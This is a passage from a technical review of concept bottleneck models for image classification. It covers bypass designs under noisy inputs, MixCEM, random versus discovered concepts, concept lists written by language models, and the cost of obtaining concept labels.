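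The test randomly changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test photograph to black or white. The table shows percentage accuracy on CUB as the share of corrected concept groups rises. The post-hoc models follow the design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which finds concept directions in a trained network, and differ from each other only in the bypass.

| Model | Photographs | None corrected | 20% | 80% | All corrected |
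|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | ordinary | 70.97 | 80.43 | 97.27 | 97.98 |
| Plain bottleneck | noisy | 14.43 | 38.26 | 96.56 | 97.98 |
| Post-hoc, no bypass | ordinary | 69.00 | 77.00 | 84.82 | 83.51 |
| Post-hoc, no bypass | noisy | 3.76 | 15.45 | 74.47 | 83.81 |
| Post-hoc, with bypass | ordinary | 71.84 | 76.32 | 86.31 | 88.13 |
| Post-hoc, with bypass | noisy | 4.26 | 9.75 | 40.56 | 50.30 |

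With everything corrected, the bypass raised accuracy by about 5 points on ordinary photographs and lowered it by about 34 on noisy ones. Results varied a good deal between training runs, but by far less than the 34-point drop.

Both plain-bottleneck rows reach 97.98% once every group is corrected, because the corrections replace every unit with a constant and leave nothing from the image. Partial correction is more informative. With 40% of the groups corrected, the plain bottleneck recovered to 77.55% on noisy photographs, but the post-hoc model with a bypass recovered to only 18.73%.

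The strict design can leave out information the task needs when the concept list is incomplete. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of the concept groups, the plain bottleneck had too little information to name the species, even with every remaining concept corrected. They argue that a model needs a bypass to do well with an incomplete list, but that the bypass goes wrong when the input shifts. A plain bottleneck with raw scores has both problems. On their two datasets with shortened lists, its accuracy fell as the expert corrected more concepts.

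### A bypass that fades when the model is unsure

Their remedy, MixCEM, keeps the bypass but weakens it on unfamiliar inputs. It extends the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector. For every concept, MixCEM learns one constant vector for "present" and one for "absent", the same for all images. It also computes a residual for each from the image, which can carry information that the concept list lacks. The vector for "present" is

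c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

where c̄⁺ is the constant, r⁺(x) the residual, p the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) the entropy of that probability, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for p = 0.5. The vector for "absent" has the same form. At p = 0.99, 92% of the residual gets through. At p = 0.9 it is 53%, and at p = 0.5 nothing does. The answer stage receives the mixture p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻, and a correction sets p in this mixture to 1 or 0.

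This depends on the model being less certain about shifted images, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found to be true, at least with noise. After training, they also use validation data to adjust the model's probabilities to match actual error rates more closely. Training prepares the model to work without the residuals by randomly dropping them and by adding a loss term that penalizes wrong answers made from the constant vectors and the true concepts alone.

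On ordinary photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model, with 76.54% against 76.67% on CUB and 74.54% against 74.42% with a quarter of the concept groups. Both were ahead of the black box. Its advantage appeared on shifted inputs:

- With 5% noise and a quarter of the concept groups on CUB, it reached 29.69% without corrections, against 24.08% for the concept embedding model.
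- On images shrunk to 25% of their size, with every concept corrected, it was up to 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding model and a version of it trained with simulated corrections.
- On an addition task, trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, its score with every concept corrected was about 31 points above the concept embedding model's and 7 above that of the version trained for corrections.

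An accuracy below 30% on noisy photographs isn't useful by itself, so MixCEM's usefulness there depends on how accurate it becomes when an expert supplies some concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a sensible minimum, which is that the model should then be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those values. MixCEM met this standard on noisy images for most datasets but not for CIFAR-10, where the concept labels came from CLIP and were unreliable. It also remained vulnerable to shifts that make a concept unrecognisable even to the expert, who then can't correct it.

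Information can also still bypass the concepts after a confident mistake, because a correction changes p in the mixture but not the weight on the residual. Perhaps this explains the results on TravelingBirds, where a new background may not make the model unsure about a wing. With the full concept list and no corrections, the plain bottleneck and the hybrid model were both more accurate than MixCEM on the changed backgrounds. With the shortened list, MixCEM was more accurate than both.

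### Which component each gain needs

When people supply the concept labels, the gains on small training sets seem to require the labels but not the bottleneck. The multitask model had most of the gain on the full X-ray set, and models that could bypass the concepts generally did best with less data on CUB and ConceptShapes. But nobody has run the multitask model on small subsets of the X-rays, so the bottleneck may still matter for the result with a quarter of the data. By contrast, the few-shot models built on CLIP use the same fixed features as the linear probe and no concept labels from people, so their advantage has to come from the constraint and the text used to build it, which leave less to learn from a handful of images.

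On shifted data, much of the gain comes from the labels and some from the bottleneck. In the medical tests of Yang and colleagues, a black box trained on the same concept data achieved most of the gain on chest X-rays but only about half of it on skin lesions, and adding a bypass around the bottleneck seemed to remove the advantage. The hybrid model's result on TravelingBirds is evidence against the bottleneck's importance, since the model beat MixCEM even though its free units could have carried the background. Training a multitask model on TravelingBirds would be an easy way to find out how much of the original 13-to-15-point gain came from the labels.

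Expert correction can improve accuracy only if the model's answer depends on the concepts, which rules out the multitask model. The answer can also use information that bypasses the concepts. Laguna and colleagues obtained larger gains from corrections with a fine-tuned black box than with a joint bottleneck on chest X-rays, and MixCEM did well on ordinary images with its bypass open. The strict bottleneck is worth using on inputs unlike the training data, provided the concept list is nearly complete. An expert is most likely to be correcting the model on those inputs, because those are the ones it gets wrong.

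## Whether the concepts must be human ones, and what they cost to obtain

The small-data calculations don't require the concepts to be human ones. They predict a benefit from any short list of directions that captures most of what determines the answer, however the list was chosen. An algorithm might extract such a list from a trained network for much less than it costs to have people label concepts.

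### Random words and random directions

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much a bottleneck loses if its concepts are random. They replace the concept layer with k untrained units that have random weights on the backbone's d features. A linear classifier on these units can imitate any linear classifier on the features themselves, with weights w, up to an average squared error of at most

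λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The error reaches zero when k equals d, which helps to explain why the Roman law terms of Tapli and colleagues did so well.

This doesn't help when data are scarce, because a layer that wide leaves as many weights to estimate as the probe has. A narrow random layer does worse still. In the noise-free setting of the second error calculation, a refitted model on k random directions has an average error of

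(1 − k/d) · (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

With 512 features, 200 examples and 50 random directions, the error is 1.2, compared with 0.61 for the baseline and 1 for a model that always predicts zero. If the 50 directions captured everything relevant, the error would be zero, so a narrow bottleneck helps only if its directions are well chosen.

Experiments with CLIP show the same dependence on the number of concepts. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, scored the CUB bird photographs against phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, as many as CLIP has features, the random phrases were as accurate as attributes written by GPT-3. They were nearly as accurate with 256, but much less so with 64. Phrases that combined random colours with "wings" did better than random words when the list was short, but worse when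 it was long, since wing colour alone can't distinguish 200 species.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limited how many concepts the last layer could use for each class. The table gives accuracy in per cent when each class uses five concepts on average. The label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from GPT-3 and their scores from CLIP, while VLG-CBM uses an object detector to look for each concept in the image.

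| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-ResNet50 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-ResNet50 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-ResNet50 | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CUB | CLIP-ResNet50 | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

Bottlenecks with named concepts were usually much more accurate than the random layer, but in the last row the random layer was 15 points more accurate than the label-free bottleneck. The ResNet-18 in that row had probably already learned to separate the 200 species, so a few random mixtures of its features were enough to identify most of them.

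The VLG-CBM column is also too favourable to named concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out that VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it, so the concept label nearly identifies the class. When they replaced every concept on CUB with nonsense such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM still came close to the black box's accuracy, using one or two concepts per prediction. When the detector searched every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words.

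### Human lists against machine-chosen ones

Yan and colleagues also compared the attributes that people defined for CUB with phrases written by GPT-3. To choose the phrases, they used the species labels to learn a small set of vectors in CLIP's feature space, then replaced each vector with the closest GPT-3 phrase. The table gives species accuracy in per cent by number of attributes.

| Concepts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 312 |
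|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' labels, weighted by confidence | 3.75 | 7.15 | 9.78 | 43.37 |
| The same attributes, scored by CLIP | 12.64 | 26.41 | 28.69 | 52.60 |
| GPT-3 phrases chosen by the search, scored by CLIP | 31.67 | 48.55 | 60.27 | 65.17 |

The comparison on short lists is unfair to the human attributes. Yan and colleagues shortened the human list by keeping the attributes with the highest total confidence, which favours common attributes that do little to distinguish species, whereas the machine search was guided by the species labels. At 312 attributes, where the human list is complete, the machine-chosen list still leads by 12.6 points, though some of that lead may come from choosing among many more candidates.

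The result is evidence against one particular concept list and its noisy labels. It provides little evidence about human vocabulary in general, because GPT-3's phrases also use human words.

### Concepts that a machine discovers and names afterwards

A more radical approach extracts concepts from a network first and names them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's features using only a few of its many units at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable pattern. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features and names each unit with one of the 20,000 most common English words.

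De Santis and colleagues start from a black box already trained for the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts candidate concepts from the black box's features.
2. GPT-4.1 compares ten images that activate a unit with ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns from those marks, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

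The third step is included because a name is only a guess about what the unit responds to. With about five concepts accounting for 95% of each class score, the resulting bottleneck had an accuracy of 73.70% on CUB, against 76.67% for the black box. On ImageNet it reached 72.18% against 76.15%, and on a set of skin-lesion images the loss was larger, 72.75% against 79.37%. The label-free bottleneck reached 58.08%, 62.20% and 61.44% on the same three datasets. On CUB, the discovered concepts also gave higher accuracy than random words when predictions used three to five concepts, but the two were similar from about ten concepts upwards.

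*AnyBottle* goes further in keeping the list short. It trains a black-box "teacher" on a frozen backbone and starts with an empty list of concepts. In each round it fits the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far and finds the images where the fit is worst. It then looks for parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. Among the concepts active there, it adds the one with the highest

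‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists concept j's activation on every image and R is the part of the teacher's output still unexplained. Naming comes last, when only a few dozen to a few hundred concepts remain.

This used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the full dictionary on five of six image datasets. How the concepts are selected matters, though less than one might expect. The guided version needed 145 concepts and trailed the teacher by 0.4 points, while bottlenecks with randomly selected concepts needed about 231 and trailed by 2.1 points. A random choice from a learned dictionary loses far less than random directions would in theory, probably because the dictionary's units already follow patterns in the data.

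The method also worked on text. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts gave 76.0% accuracy, against 73.6% for a probe on almost 26,000.

These results weaken the claim that a short list must come from people, but they don't test it where data are scarce. The teacher learns from the full training set, and its outputs determine which concepts enter the bottleneck. A teacher trained on a few images per class would be poor, and so would the concepts selected from its outputs. *AnyBottle* reports an example of a poor teacher on the medical sentences. The bottleneck reached only 43.8% when the teacher was a language model with no training on the task, while the probe, trained directly on the labels, reached 70.9%.

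A teacher can also be accurate because it uses a shortcut, and *AnyBottle* warns that the bottleneck will then reproduce that shortcut. On TravelingBirds, for example, a teacher would learn to use the forest path behind the cuckoos. The selection step searches for regions that the teacher uses and the bottleneck doesn't, so it would probably add "forest path" to the list of concepts. A person reading a short list could notice and remove it, but deleting concepts lowered accuracy in most of the tests by Bénard and colleagues.

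### What people add to the list

Someone who lists "wing colour" as a concept and leaves out "forest path" is specifying which cues should count, information that the training images can't supply. This is how the concept lists for MetaShift and KnoBo helped against misleading cues. A language model can make some of the same judgements. Gong and colleagues, for example, ask one to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and don't describe shortcuts such as the background. But the instruction to avoid backgrounds came from people who knew that backgrounds mislead.

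An expert can also check the values of human concepts. In one skin-lesion image, the model of De Santis and colleagues wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. A dermatologist could make that change because the name refers to something she can look for. Nobody can correct a random direction this way, and correcting a discovered concept is safe only if its name describes what the unit detects.

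People's concept lists can, however, be incomplete in ways that distort the concepts on them. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, descending below the surface shortens both. The two concepts seem to behave in a contradictory way because depth is missing from the list.

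To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare human concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. Two human concepts r and l are "frustrated" by a discovered direction j if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj)

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two human concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the discovered direction. In the example, the two distances are opposed to each other, but both are opposed to depth, so the signs disagree. The similarities give more weight to directions that change a black box's prediction. In 50 simulations of each geometry, this measure was higher for the round Earth than for the flat one, while ordinary similarity did not distinguish them.

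If the black box is linear, the method's measure is zero, because only one direction affects the prediction and the signs always agree. The method therefore can't diagnose a concept list by comparing it with a linear probe on CLIP. Where the method does work, a discovered direction could show people what to add to their list.

### Errors in concepts written by language models

Most recent bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model, which takes far less time than consulting experts. Some of these concepts can't be seen in a photograph. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" in the concept list of the label-free bottleneck, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among concepts for skin lesions.

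Other phrases are true but don't describe the image. In the bottleneck of Yang and colleagues, the three most heavily weighted concepts included "heaviest living species of bovid" for "water buffalo" and "great tool for pounding object" for "hammer". CLIP's text encoder may place such phrases close to the class name itself. An image would then score highly on the bovid phrase because the model recognised a water buffalo, even though Yang and colleagues had removed the class names from the phrases.

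A visible concept can also get the wrong score. In human evaluations, Yang and colleagues found that their concepts were mostly factual and recognisable to CLIP, but CLIP was less reliable on the more varied and specific ones, which often distinguish similar classes. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study in which a bottleneck classifier did better with CLIP's concept scores than with the true concepts. The earlier study concluded that CLIP does not learn the individual concepts well.

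High accuracy doesn't rule out any of these errors, since models that use long lists of random words as concepts are accurate too. Checking how well a model predicts its own concepts is more informative. De Santis and colleagues did this on CUB with a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Concepts written by a language model and labelled by the object detector averaged 0.62, and the worst tenth averaged 0.46. The discovered concepts averaged 0.90. Each model was scored against its own machine-made labels, so the scores measure how learnable the labels are, not whether they are correct.

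### The price of a concept label

Money spent on having people label concepts could instead buy more images. Whether the labels are the better purchase depends on the price of each, though Koh and colleagues argue that they are worth buying when adding another patient is expensive.

Let a be the cost of an image with its answer, b the cost of one concept label, and k the number of concepts. If the bottleneck model needs only a share s of the images to match the standard model, concepts are the cheaper choice when s(a + kb) < a, or

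b/a < (1/s − 1)/k

On the knee X-rays, s was about 25% with ten concepts, so a concept label is worth buying if it costs less than 30% of the price of another graded X-ray. The limit falls quickly as the saving in images shrinks:

| Share of images the bottleneck model needs | Highest price of a concept label, relative to a labelled image (10 concepts) |
|---|---|
| 18% | 45% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% |
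| 92% | 0.9% |

The shares of 18% and 92% are the two cases from the calculation with noisy answers.

Suppose that labeling ten concepts per image improves accuracy as much as collecting four times as many images. Which option is cheaper depends on the prices, and the ones here are invented. If a patient visit with a graded X-ray costs $100 and each finding costs $5, then 1,000 X-rays with ten findings each cost $150,000, while 4,000 graded X-rays without findings cost $400,000, so labeling concepts is cheaper. If a bird photograph with its species name costs 10 cents and each attribute costs 5 cents, then 1,000 photographs with ten attributes each cost $600, while 4,000 photographs without attributes cost $400, so collecting more photographs is cheaper.

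The choice is closer for a hospital that already has an archive of X-rays and pays only for a radiologist's time. If a grade takes a minute and each of the ten findings takes 15 seconds, labeling 1,000 X-rays with both takes 3,500 minutes, and grading 4,000 X-rays takes 4,000 minutes. But if the bottleneck model needed 30% as many images as the standard model instead of 25%, the standard model would need only 3,333 grades and would be cheaper. The 25% figure isn't precise enough to settle such a case, particularly given the filled-in zeros among the concept labels.

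Koh and colleagues compared their models at equal numbers of X-rays, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared theirs at equal numbers of images. Neither comparison shows which model is better for the same money. A test at equal cost should also include a multitask model, because anyone who has paid for concept labels can use them to train one.

When concepts are labeled by class instead of by image, the labeling work per photograph approaches zero as the collection grows. Someone with a field guide could fill in a table of 200 species by 112 attributes once, and every later photograph would get its labels from its species name. On CUB, though, such labels gave the bottleneck models little or no advantage in accuracy.

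Machine labelling has made concept labels much cheaper. De Santis and colleagues paid about 14 cents to have GPT-4.1 mark one concept in roughly 1,000 images, and 2 cents to name it, or about $44 for all 278 concepts on CUB. On ImageNet they used 2,648 concepts and labelled fewer than 0.1% of all image-concept pairs, for about $370. At these prices, concept labels cost little compared with the images, and the main concern is the quality of the labels.

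They compared GPT-4.1's labels on CUB with those of the crowd workers. The two agreed on 65.9% of image-attribute pairs, on 69.5% when GPT-4.1 also had example images of the concept, and on 74.0% when it labelled one image at a time instead of a grid of 25. The workers' mistakes lower these figures. But if the test images were an ordinary random sample, always answering "absent" might have matched the workers' labels more often than GPT-4.1 did, since most attributes are absent from most birds.

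More labels can make up for random mistakes. If a concept is present in half the images and the labeller is wrong 30% of the time, equally often in both directions, the average difference between images marked "present" and "absent" is only 40% of the true difference. Measuring it as precisely as with error-free labels then takes about six times as many labels (1/0.4²). By the same arithmetic, labelling one image at a time would cut the number of labels needed by about a third, but it requires 25 times as many calls to GPT-4.1, so the less accurate grid is the better choice unless images are scarce.

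More labels don't correct systematic mistakes. De Santis and colleagues found skin-tone terms among the concepts for moles, probably because the highlighting used to mark the important region of each image changed the look of the surrounding skin, and GPT-4.1 treated this as a feature of the lesion. Labelling another thousand images for those concepts would repeat the mistake.
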